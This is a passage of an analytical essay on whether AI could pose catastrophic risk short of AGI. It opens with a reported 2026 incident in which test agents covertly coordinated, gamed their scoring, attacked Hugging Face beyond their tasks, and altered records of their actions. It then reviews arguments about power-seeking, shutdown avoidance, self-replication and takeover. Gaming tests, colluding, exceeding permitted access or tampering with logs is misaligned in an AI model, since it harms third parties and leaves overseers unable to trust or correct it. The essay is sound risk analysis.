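In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security exercises attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents later joined the attack.

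Many of the agents had exercises that were unintentionally impossible. They began to work together on ways to fool or tamper with the program that scored them. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and that stealing the answers seems to have mattered less. Some agents risked spoiling their own results by running experiments to get information for the others. The agents' written reasoning shows that they joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks.

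This is much closer to a goal failure than to a capability failure. OpenAI wanted the agents to solve the exercises, and they competently pursued a passing score instead. It also fits the right-hand column of the table above. The effects spread from a test to another company, and the agents remained competent, together achieving things none could have achieved alone. They also did extensive research on altering the records of their own actions, and METR found small alterations in about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated. A goal failure can therefore interfere with the evidence people need to notice it.

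Hundreds of agents working toward a common end for several days don't look like a hot mess. Sharing results may have helped, since agents could correct one another's mistakes, much as averaging reduces variance. But the agents weren't consistently clever, and they worked hard to get around a check that they wrongly believed the scoring program would make. Those that joined the attack were also a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, although many of the others may never have found the channel. The incident shows that coherent failures occur in real systems and that a small share of agents can cause a serious one, but a single incident can't show how common such failures are.

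METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long records. A small part of the communication was missing from their data. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though METR says nothing removed was important to its conclusions except where the report notes it.

The cause is still uncertain. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigations of such incidents to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the root causes. The type of failure depends on what training rewarded. If it rewarded high scores however the agents got them, the objective was badly specified, as Hägele and colleagues feared. If it rewarded only honest solutions, the agents learned the wrong goal from a correct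 reward, like the agent in CoinRun.

### How the International AI Safety Report classifies malfunctions

Governments have adopted a broad notion of malfunction. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and more than 100 other experts, reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI. It is part of a series that the countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain requested. According to a summary by the sustainable-development institute IISD, the report divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. Malfunctions include both reliability problems and possible loss of control.

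Reliability problems include false information, faulty code and misleading medical advice. According to Inside Privacy, a blog about technology law, the report says that no combination of current methods eliminates such failures entirely. This claim is similar to Yampolskiy's rule but more cautious, because it covers only present-day systems and methods. The report adds that agents could make these problems worse, because they act more autonomously and people have less opportunity to intervene before a failure does harm. Williams and Yampolskiy also included delay and human attention among the conditions for preventing accidents.

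Loss of control means that one or more AI systems operate beyond anyone's control. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, calls it a hypothesised risk and says regaining control could be expensive or impossible.

Reliability problems correspond roughly to capability failures, and goal failures are one way people might lose control. The match is imperfect because the report's categories depend partly on how bad the consequences are. The CoinRun agent, for example, had a goal failure, but nobody lost control of anything. The attack on Hugging Face, five months after the report came out, falls between the report's two kinds of malfunction. The agents did far more than make mistakes, and for several days they acted outside the limits OpenAI had set. But most of the activity ended once many of their runs had stopped, so the incident fell well short of a permanent loss of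 control.

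## Why a partial advance toward general intelligence can be enough for a risk argument

The agents that attacked Hugging Face competently did something OpenAI had never wanted, when experts still disagreed about whether any AGI existed. But an attack on one company is far from a catastrophe. Anyone who argues that AI is an existential risk without AGI has to explain how such failures could become catastrophic before machines can match people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

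### The weaker argument in full

With every step written out, the argument that starts from the weaker premise is:

1. Developers aim at systems for open-ended tasks.
2. They partly succeed, whether or not AGI ever results.
3. Systems for open-ended tasks can fail competently, and one fault can affect what they do in many domains.
4. Developers can reach a level, short of AGI, at which some of these failures would be catastrophic.
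5. Therefore AI could cause a catastrophe even if nobody ever builds AGI.

Line 1 gives little support to a risk argument by itself, because people can aim very high and fail harmlessly. In 1958 the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected a machine based on the perceptron, an early neural network, to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious. In the 1980s Japan invested heavily in its Fifth Generation project, and companies took up "expert systems", programs full of rules that human experts had written. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) recounts these episodes in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. The expert systems often couldn't adapt to new situations, and by the end of the decade the money and enthusiasm had gone. The machines could do too little for their failures to endanger the world.

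So partial success needs its own evidence. The best current evidence is that agents choose their own steps through software tasks that would take a person hours, although people often have to intervene. Experiments also support line 3. The CoinRun agent ran skilfully to the wrong place, and the language models gave different answers about marriage after they were trained on insecure code.

The argument depends most on line 4. Partial success comes in degrees, and developers might never get beyond agents that can speed up a shop's website but bungle a fraud investigation. Lines 1 to 3 would then be true without any risk of catastrophe. Line 4 holds only if AI becomes dangerous at some level below AGI and developers can reach that level. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so the support for line 4 comes mostly from arguments about what a machine would need to overpower people.

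### Prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger define the danger by its effects, without reference to intelligence. They call an AI system *prepotent* if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and if no group of people could then stop or reverse the change, even if everyone alive agreed that they should. They count any collection of automated decision-making units as a system, so a thousand programs from rival companies could be prepotent together. A system can also become prepotent after people start using it.

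They name three capabilities that might each be enough. The first is technological autonomy, which means outperforming the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals at independent research and engineering. Such a system could build other prepotent systems, or expand its own activities until people could contend with it no better than other animals can with human industry. The second is replication speed, the ability to copy itself and consume the Earth's resources too quickly for people to intervene. The third is social acumen, the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually.

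Critch and Krueger illustrate replication speed with a virus that kills a large organism. The virus takes the organism's cells apart for material to make more viruses, and the organism dies as a side effect. The virus can do this without being more intelligent than its host because it only has to overwhelm or get around the immune system, which is a problem in a single domain.

The comparison with a virus shows that something need not be more intelligent than people to destroy them, but it is weaker evidence that a narrow program could do so. A virus gets everything it needs to copy itself from the cell it infects. A program spreading across the internet can also use computers that are already there, but people maintain those computers and supply the electricity. To keep copying itself against their wishes, the program would eventually have to run power stations and factories, or get people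 to run them, which takes much broader skills than breaking into computers.

The other two capabilities are also less narrow than they first appear. A system that could outdo all the world's scientists and engineers could probably do most other intellectual work too, so it may already be an AGI. For social acumen, Critch and Krueger cite the Holocaust, which they attribute largely to one man's influential words at a time of geopolitical unrest. He had human general intelligence, as well as a party and later an army. The example shows that persuasion can be catastrophic without superhuman intelligence, but not that a machine lacking many ordinary human abilities could do the same.

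Critch and Krueger also explain why a prepotent system would be likely to kill people. Human beings need oxygen, liquid water, complex food and a narrow range of temperatures, pressures and radiation levels, whereas machines can work under the ocean, in space and on Mars. A large enough change to any one of these conditions would be fatal. They compare an arbitrarily chosen prepotent system to an arbitrarily chosen planet, where people would almost certainly die. Developers don't choose their systems arbitrarily, and Critch and Krueger accept that the odds depend on how much effort people put into safety. They don't try to estimate those odds.

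Critch and Krueger argue that prepotent AI is probably physically possible, since there is no reason to think evolution made people the best possible at controlling their environment. Line 4 also requires that developers be able to build something dangerous. In 2020 they thought nobody had done so, because the AI systems then in use were too limited, both in what they could do and in where people used them, to be an existential risk.

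### Carlsmith's three properties

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimates how likely people are to become able to build dangerous systems, and how likely a catastrophe is to follow. He doesn't ask whether the systems would be AGIs. He asks whether they would have three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, political or military strategy, and persuasion.
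- **Agentic planning.** It makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** Its model is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the environment.

A strategically aware system could work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if people tried to switch it off. AlphaGo plans but has no strategic awareness, because its model covers only the Go board. A program that writes an excellent business plan when asked isn't necessarily an agentic planner, since it may not be choosing its words to achieve a goal.

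Carlsmith's standard requires higher performance than AGI does, but on fewer tasks. A machine that beat the best hackers and strategists but couldn't teach a class or comfort a patient might meet it. Carlsmith says the standard doesn't require AGI. He also acknowledges that it probably includes some systems too weak to threaten anyone, and he knows of no capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

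Carlsmith includes planning and strategic awareness because power helps with almost any objective. A capable planner that understands this has an incentive to seek power, whatever else it is trying to achieve. He contrasts such a system with a nuclear meltdown, where the contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread or to outwit the people cleaning it up. If an AI system doesn't seek power, the harm it can do is more easily limited by the power it already has, and people have a better chance of noticing and correcting the problem. On this view, a broad assistant that doesn't seek power may be much safer than a narrower system that plans to get it.

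Carlsmith then gives a probability for each of six claims about the period up to 2070, each assuming that the earlier ones are true.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with the three properties | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Building ones that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
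| Some of them seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05,

or about a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe by this route. The first factor is about whether such systems are achievable. The product rises and falls in proportion to it if the other factors stay the same, so it would be about 8 per cent if the systems were certain to be achievable. Carlsmith thinks it would be "weirdly confident" to put the first factor below 10 per cent. At 10 per cent, the product would still be about 0.8 per cent.

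A sceptic could reduce the product to zero by proving that nobody can build systems with the three properties. A proof that AGI is impossible wouldn't be enough, because a system may have all three properties without matching people at nearly everything. The proof would also have to cover hacking, strategy and research, where a machine might excel without being broadly competent.

The individual figures are guesses. Carlsmith says his central estimate moves between about 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood, and that low and high values for the six factors give results from about 1 to 40 per cent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. He also warns that a long list of claims can make the result too low, because people hesitate to give any single claim a very high probability. When he compressed the argument into three claims, he again got about 5 per cent,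 though by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

The product is also a lower bound, even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI. Systems that lack one of the three properties might seek power anyway, or developers might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

Carlsmith also gives reasons for hope, some of which apply especially to partial advances. If capabilities grow gradually, weaker systems will probably fail first, in ways that people can see and contain. Governments may then pass laws or sign international agreements, and companies may recall products. Nuclear accidents contributed to a large reduction in the use of nuclear power in the United States. A long period of partly successful AI could therefore be safer than a sudden jump to AGI. But Carlsmith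 points out that this may not work if safe methods cost more than risky ones, because careful developers would fall behind. Some systems might also behave well for years after deployment, until seeking power was worth the risk of being caught.

### Risk without an intelligence explosion

Some sceptics accept that people may build AGI but reject Good's "intelligence explosion", in which machines would then design ever better machines. In *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, the machine-learning researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2015) answers that she would expect general AI to be an existential risk even if she knew an explosion was impossible.

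She gives six reasons. Companies, governments and researchers have incentives to keep making AI more powerful, and human intelligence is probably not the limit. Sufficiently advanced systems would tend to preserve themselves and acquire resources, whatever their objectives. They may do what people asked for instead of what people wanted. Common sense and ethics are hard to write in code. A system that understood human values perfectly might still not adopt them, just as people understand that evolution "designed" them to reproduce but still eat sugar that does them no good. A system with internet access could copy itself onto thousands of computers and might then be impossible to shut down.

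Krakovna argues that humans could lose control even if progress is slower. Academic and government institutions react slowly, so they might not keep up with a machine that took months or even years to reach or pass human level. Some researchers would also be tempted to skip inconvenient precautions, such as keeping a system off the internet.

Her essay is still about general AI, which she defines as AI that can perform most tasks humans can. She therefore doesn't need line 2 of the usual argument, the step from AGI to machines far more capable than people, but keeps the strong premise.

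However, several of her reasons don't depend on general ability. As an example of an unintended result, she describes an extremely narrow program that had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, on a configurable circuit board. It instead designed a makeshift radio that picked up a suitable signal from nearby computers. She also notes that computer viruses are already hard to get rid of. She expects these problems to be much worse in a general system, because it would be more powerful and harder to understand. If so, the danger increases with capability, and there is no obvious reason for it to start only when a machine becomes an AGI.

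### How much of the risk depends on AGI

Other writers tie the existential danger to AGI or to something beyond it. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* argues that the threat arises as we get close to systems that match or surpass human intelligence, and that AI companies are not very close to building anything that could threaten us. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* examines a case based on superhuman systems that have their own goals and can take control of the future from people.

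An example with invented numbers shows why the difference between these views matters. Suppose AI will end up at one of three levels of capability, each with its own chance of catastrophe.

| Level that AI reaches | Probability | Chance of catastrophe at that level | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: little beyond precisely specified tasks | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle: many open-ended tasks, but short of AGI | 0.3 | 1% | 0.3% |
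| High: AGI or beyond | 0.2 | 10% | 2.0% |

The total risk is 2.3 per cent, and most of it comes from the high level. Suppose the high level turns out to be impossible, so developers who would have reached it stop at the middle level. The middle level then has a probability of 0.5, and the total risk is 0.5 × 1 per cent, or 0.5 per cent. That would cut the risk by about four fifths, but the remaining 1 in 200 chance of catastrophe is still far more than anyone would accept from a new bridge.

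In a model where harm begins only at AGI, the middle level carries no chance of catastrophe. The total risk starts at 2 per cent, and the same proof that AGI is impossible reduces it to zero. So people who agree about the feasibility of AGI can disagree about whether its impossibility would make us safe, because they disagree about how dangerous the middle level is.

The result depends heavily on the middle level's chance of catastrophe. If that chance were 5 per cent, the total risk would start at 3.5 per cent and the proof would reduce it only to 2.5 per cent. If it were 0.01 per cent, the proof would remove more than 99 per cent of the risk. This chance expresses line 4 as a number, and nobody can measure it reliably.

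The example also assumes that all the probability from the high level moves to the middle level. But a proof that AGI is impossible might also show that many open-ended tasks are out of reach. Landgrebe and Smith's argument would show this if it were sound, since they think machines can't handle new situations. If the high level's entire 0.2 moved to the low level, the remaining risk would be 0.3 per cent. A sceptic would have to show that the middle level is unreachable or harmless to remove that remaining risk.

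### The first-step fallacy

Describing AI in terms of low, middle and high levels may lead readers to assume that each advance is a step toward AGI. Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early critic of AI. People commit it when they treat any improvement in a program, however trivial, as progress along a continuum that ends in real intelligence. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

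Mitchell puts this first among four fallacies that make people overconfident about AI. She notes that people called Deep Blue the first step of an AI revolution, and later said much the same of IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. She agrees with Dreyfus that the obstacle has always been giving machines common sense, which researchers have repeatedly failed to do.

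The objection that today's systems may not be a step toward AGI is a good one against anyone who infers from impressive chatbots that AGI must be next. It has less force against the weaker risk argument, which doesn't require them to be such a step. An agent that finds out why a website is slow and fixes it has done an open-ended task, whether or not its successors ever become AGIs. Such a system can still cause harm, even if it is no closer to AGI.

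The objection does apply to line 4, however. If no existing system is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, anyone who accepts line 4 has to extrapolate from today's agents to more dangerous ones. This extrapolation is shorter than one to AGI, but skill at fixing websites might not lead to the ability to run a research programme or deceive a government. The case for line 4 therefore needs evidence about those abilities in particular.

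Naming the fallacy also doesn't show that there is no path to general intelligence. Gliders, for example, were a step toward powered aircraft. Some of the difficulties that Mitchell described in 2021 have also shrunk. Machines have become better at carrying on a conversation, which she listed among their hardest challenges. She also pointed to failed predictions about self-driving cars, which now carry passengers in a limited number of cities. This progress is a reason not to treat common sense as a fixed barrier, though it doesn't prove that every remaining difficulty will be overcome.

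Another of Mitchell's fallacies, "wishful mnemonics", bears on line 3. The computer scientist Drew McDermott used the term in 1976 to criticize researchers who give parts of a program names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL, and so assume what they ought to prove. He suggested using a name like G0034 instead, and then trying to convince people that G0034 does some part of understanding. Mitchell finds the same habit in statements that AlphaGo has the "goal" of beating the best players, and a critic could make the same complaint about the terms "goal failure" and "strategic awareness".

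Carlsmith can answer this because he doesn't assume any particular mechanism inside the machine. He counts a system as a planner if treating it as one predicts its behaviour well enough. The CoinRun agent would still run to the right-hand wall if we renamed its goal G0034. Evidence can also count against line 3 under this standard. When a model's errors vary unpredictably, as Hägele and colleagues often found, describing them as the pursuit of a goal predicts little, so we should drop that description.

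### Two senses of "intelligence"

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to the usual risk argument on logical grounds. They reduce it to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI is an existential risk for humanity.

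Line 2 is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which implies that a highly intelligent machine could care only about making paperclips. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true when read charitably, but that these readings use "intelligence" in different senses. Line 1 is about general intelligence, the kind people have but at a higher level, while Line 2 is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

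They argue that using one sense of "intelligence" throughout doesn't help. If both premises are about general intelligence, line 2 becomes doubtful. People can reflect on their goals and change them, so something far more intelligent should be able to do so too. If both are about instrumental intelligence, line 1 becomes doubtful. AlphaGo is already better than any human at reaching its goal, but it threatens nobody because it can't consider anything beyond the Go board.

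To become dangerous, a Go program would have to reason about the world outside the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A machine that could overpower humanity would have to think like the general. Müller and Cannon ask why such a machine could work out that killing everyone would help it win at Go, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go.

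According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, Mitchell made a similar point in a debate with Russell, arguing that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people mean when they give it incomplete instructions. Krakovna's point about evolution and sugar is a reply to this, since understanding what someone wants is different from wanting it too.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström develops that reply. He argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, and he can't think of any kind of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. A superintelligent paperclip maker could reflect on whether to preserve ecosystems instead. But it would have to judge the two goals by the number of paperclips that result, because it has no other standard. Switching to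 ecosystems would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it would keep its original goal.

An AI whose goal is to make paperclips might change that goal under pressure. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that offers to build and maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the paperclip maker adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and threatens to destroy the paperclip maker and every paperclip within reach if it refuses. The paperclip maker would accept because accepting leads to more paperclips, so its original goal would still be the reason for the change.

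Häggström also distinguishes two senses in which a thought can be "accessible" to a machine, which are that the machine can consider it and that the machine would come to believe it. A superintelligence could consider any thought that people can, but greater intelligence can make a belief less likely. For example, an intelligent agent is less likely than a foolish one to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. Similarly, the machine will correctly reject the claim that keeping promises is better than breaking them if "better" means "leading to more wins at Go". If "better" means "in line with the Ten Commandments", the machine may accept the claim without caring about it.

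This reply could fail if morality is objective. For that to happen, Häggström says, objective moral truths would have to exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to discover them, and knowing them would have to move it to act on them. A superintelligent paperclip maker would then probably give up paperclips. Häggström concedes that his argument would in that case be partly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal. He doubts that all three conditions hold but doesn't rule it out, so he concludes that the possibility lowers the risk without removing it. Even if the conditions do hold, we might not be safe, since Müller and Cannon themselves allow that a superintelligent being might judge human extinction to be the best outcome.

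Häggström shows that the usual argument can use "intelligence" in one sense throughout. But he pictures a machine that measures everything against a single clear goal, and neural networks may not have such a goal. A machine with vague or conflicting goals might well revise them when it reflected on them, as people do. The revised goals could be better or worse for us, and people have sometimes settled on terrible goals after reflection.

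The weaker argument avoids most of this dispute because it uses neither of Müller and Cannon's premises. It requires only that some systems can look far enough beyond their assigned tasks to do great harm, and that reflection doesn't reliably stop them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face looked beyond their exercises, and recognising that the attack was outside their tasks didn't stop them. The incident is evidence about the middle level, but not about what a superintelligence would do on reflection, because the agents were not superintelligent.

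Müller and Cannon reach a conclusion close to the weaker argument. They write that the main danger is highly capable instrumental AI, which could do significant and perhaps catastrophic damage if people design or use it badly. In their view, this danger doesn't come from superintelligence, and controlling instrumental AI would be a very different problem from controlling a superintelligent system.

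## Which risks remain if general intelligence is never reached

Suppose progress in AI stops for good short of AGI. Machines still write software and trade shares, but none ever matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A takeover by a superintelligence could not happen, because a superintelligence would also be an AGI. Other warnings about AI don't involve superintelligence, and whether each still holds depends on how capable AI must be to cause the harm it describes.

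### Four ways for humanity to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, treat a halt in progress as one of several ways in which humanity might escape destruction. The three philosophers start from an argument with two premises:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

Humanity survives if either premise is false. Premise 1 is false if scientific or engineering barriers halt AI progress for good (a technical plateau), or if humanity bans research into more powerful systems (a cultural plateau). Premise 2 is false if powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity (alignment), or if people can reliably detect and disable systems with destructive goals (oversight).

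They consider the next few thousand years. Their notion of destruction includes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It doesn't include a future in which AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives.

"Extremely powerful" here means having the kind of capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival. A technical plateau in this sense is safe by definition, because it requires progress to stop before AI reaches that level. A proof that AGI is impossible would guarantee such a plateau only if no AI short of AGI could destroy humanity, which the weaker risk argument denies.

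### Whether progress will stop in time

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that a technical plateau will save us, partly because AI systems of roughly human intelligence could set off Good's intelligence explosion. Even without superintelligence, they argue, millions of human-level systems in charge of large parts of the economy and of weapons could come into conflict with people, a danger they call "supernumerosity". Both arguments depend on machines reaching roughly human-level intelligence, so neither should worry someone who thinks AGI is impossible.

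Cappelen and colleagues' evidence that such machines are on the way is more relevant. Language models have become predictably more accurate as developers used more computing power, a pattern called a scaling law, and they have gained new abilities. Critics such as Marcus reply that larger language models still won't be able to plan. Others worry that developers will run out of human writing to train models on, and that models learn badly from text that other models produced. Cappelen and colleagues answer that these obstacles may matter more over the next few decades than over thousands of years.

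That answer depends heavily on the length of time considered. Suppose researchers have a 5 per cent chance per century of getting past whatever barrier has stopped them. The chance that the barrier lasts 3,000 years is then 0.95³⁰, or about 21 per cent. But a barrier that follows from mathematics, such as the one Landgrebe and Smith believe they have found, would last for ever. Even a plateau of two or three centuries would matter a great deal to everyone alive now.

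The other routes are a ban, alignment and oversight, and each has its own difficulties. A ban requires rival governments and companies to agree that AI is dangerous and to give up its rewards together. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident could lead to such an agreement, but a small accident probably wouldn't persuade anyone and a very large one is less likely to happen. People would also have to blame AI for the accident and see no easy way to fix the system responsible. Alignment may fail because AI systems and people compete for resources, or because the systems resist human control. Oversight relies on people and off switches that can fail, and small chances of failure add up over thousands of years.

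### Multiplying the chances of failure

Humanity is destroyed only if all four routes fail. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, where the first head saves everyone. Let *t*, *c*, *a* and *o* be the chances that a technical plateau, a cultural plateau, alignment and oversight succeed, each on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. Then

P(destruction) = (1 − *t*)(1 − *c*)(1 − *a*)(1 − *o*).

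They try several sets of numbers, each belonging to an imaginary person.

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | "Alignment fan" | "Cultural plateau fan" | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Humanity is destroyed** | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

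The strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine about each route, but by a factor of 6,561 about the chance of destruction. Another imaginary person, who gives each route somewhere between 5 and 25 per cent, ends up with a chance of destruction between about 32 and 81 per cent. (The article prints the lower figure as 24, but 0.75⁴ is about 0.32.)

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the chance of destruction is significant, at least 5 per cent or so. If you think the two kinds of plateau together have an 80 per cent chance of saving humanity, you can keep the chance of destruction down to 5 per cent only if you also think alignment and oversight together have a 75 per cent chance of saving it if neither plateau does (0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05). Being fairly confident of a plateau is therefore not enough by itself to put the risk that low. Someone who gives the plateaus a 95 per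 cent chance can reach 5 per cent even if they think alignment and oversight have no chance of working.

Estimates of the probability of doom rely on guesses. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating this probability. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides it into four components, and its authors knew of no expert estimates of them.

The philosopher Leonard Dung objects that humanity might survive in some other way, for example because well-behaved AI systems restrain dangerous ones. The product would then be only an upper limit on the risk. In a reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this in principle but doubt that they have left out much. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. Once you have allowed for illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, he is unlikely to stay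 away for any other reason. This comparison makes the method look more reliable than it is, because we know from experience why people miss parties but have no experience of extremely powerful machines.

Someone who thinks AGI is impossible need not set *t* at 100 per cent. If they allow a 10 per cent chance that developers could still build something powerful enough to destroy humanity, and share the moderate optimist's other figures, the chance of destruction is 0.1 × 0.5³, or 1.25 per cent.

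### Harm that builds up

The survival-stories argument is mostly about what very powerful AI systems might do. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that weaker systems could also cause an existential catastrophe if their effects accumulated. Under her decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence taking control of the world's resources. Under the accumulative hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society until a triggering event causes a collapse it can't recover from. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission of greenhouse gas seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

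She illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have by then made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals command networks of hacked household devices, and laboratories with little expertise use AI to design deadlier pathogens. Governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one. Then the following happens:

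1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once.
2. Blackouts disrupt essential services, and financial markets that AI had already made unstable collapse.
3. Protests and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people so distrustful and divided that governments struggle to restore order.
4. Faults in AI systems that once seemed minor get worse and spread to hospitals and communication networks.
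5. Governments are too busy at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.
6. Civilisation breaks down, possibly for good.

In the decisive case, one system affects nearly every part of society, whereas here many systems each affect a few parts, and the damage grows where their effects combine. No single system has to be able to overpower people, but the scenario does need capable AI. The machines in her scenario replace 40 per cent of jobs and maintain and improve themselves, so they can do much more than precisely specified tasks, even if they fall short of AGI.

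The individual steps in Kasirzadeh's scenario are easier to believe than the whole sequence. Disinformation and cyberattacks are familiar, automated trading has already caused a crash, and engineers have studied how the failure of one power station can spread through a grid. There is no comparable evidence that these problems would combine as she describes. Detail can also make a story seem more likely, even though each added step lowers its probability. Kasirzadeh presents the scenario as a thought experiment and proposes computer simulations to test the hypothesis behind it.

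### A danger that gives no warning

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh applies Kasirzadeh's distinction to the survival-stories framework in her commentary *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025). She argues that a technical plateau wouldn't end a danger that builds up, because the danger comes from how widely institutions use AI and how closely those uses are connected. Banks, governments and armies could keep installing existing systems.

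Vredenburgh compares this to a financial crisis, which no single powerful bank causes on purpose. As regulation loosened over several decades, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so individual failures did little damage and didn't lead to stricter rules. The system seemed sound until reserves fell below a tipping point, after which a shock could bring it down. If AI weakens society in the same way, there may be no early accidents to frighten governments into a ban. Vredenburgh suggests adapting the stress tests that central banks have used since the last crisis to find out how much of a shock banks can withstand. Researchers would first have to work out how to test a whole society.

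Cappelen and colleagues reply that their framework already covers slow destruction. They wouldn't call it a technical plateau if fairly weak AI systems caused human extinction over hundreds of years, because those systems were evidently powerful enough to do it. This reply keeps the framework consistent but makes it less useful. People could see that progress had stopped and still not know whether they had reached a technical plateau in the framework's sense, because that depends on what the existing systems would eventually do to them.

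Vredenburgh also doubts that governments can rely on the precautionary principle, the rule that decision-makers should avoid policies with a sufficient chance of very serious harm. The rule leaves open whether to judge each decision separately or all of them together. Suppose a government forbids anything with more than a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and each of 1,000 new uses of AI adds an independent chance of 0.01 per cent. Every use would be allowed, yet the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 9.5 per cent. She expects politicians to judge decisions one at a time, because they have been short-sighted about climate change.

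Cappelen and colleagues agree with Vredenburgh about the politics, and add that a European ban would do little if the United States and China carried on. But they think that applying the principle ideally would require a ban at some point. One reason is that society comes to depend on AI, so this year's development makes next year's harder to stop, and an ideal decision-maker would count that future danger against developing AI now. The other is that the risk eventually rises above whatever level the principle allows, even if nobody can identify when. The first reason does answer Vredenburgh, because dependence makes each step riskier than it looks. The second works only if decision-makers already add the risks of the steps together, which she doubts they will do.

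### AI as a cause of other catastrophes

AI could also make a different kind of catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) borrows the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a risk factor, which raises the chance of an existential catastrophe or reduces people's ability to respond to one, but may not be an existential risk in itself. The usual example is a war between great powers. Humanity would probably survive the fighting, but the countries involved might use nuclear or biological weapons, or develop worse ones.

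Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen propose that AI is already a risk factor, even without AGI. One pathway they describe is rivalry between states. In 2017 China published a plan to become a leading power in AI, and an American commission later warned that America's technological predominance was under threat. Statements like these encourage governments to believe they are in a race, which can make them less willing to cooperate, more willing to neglect safety, and keener to invest in autonomous weapons. The result could be an "AI cold war", which would raise the chance of armed conflict and divert resources from other dangers. If the conflict involved nuclear powers, it could become a catastrophe without AGI.

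Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point out that worry about losing technological leadership could itself be a risk if it adds to the sense of an arms race. This risk doesn't require very capable AI, because governments can act on the worry even if it is mistaken. AI could therefore help to start a war even if it later proved disappointing.

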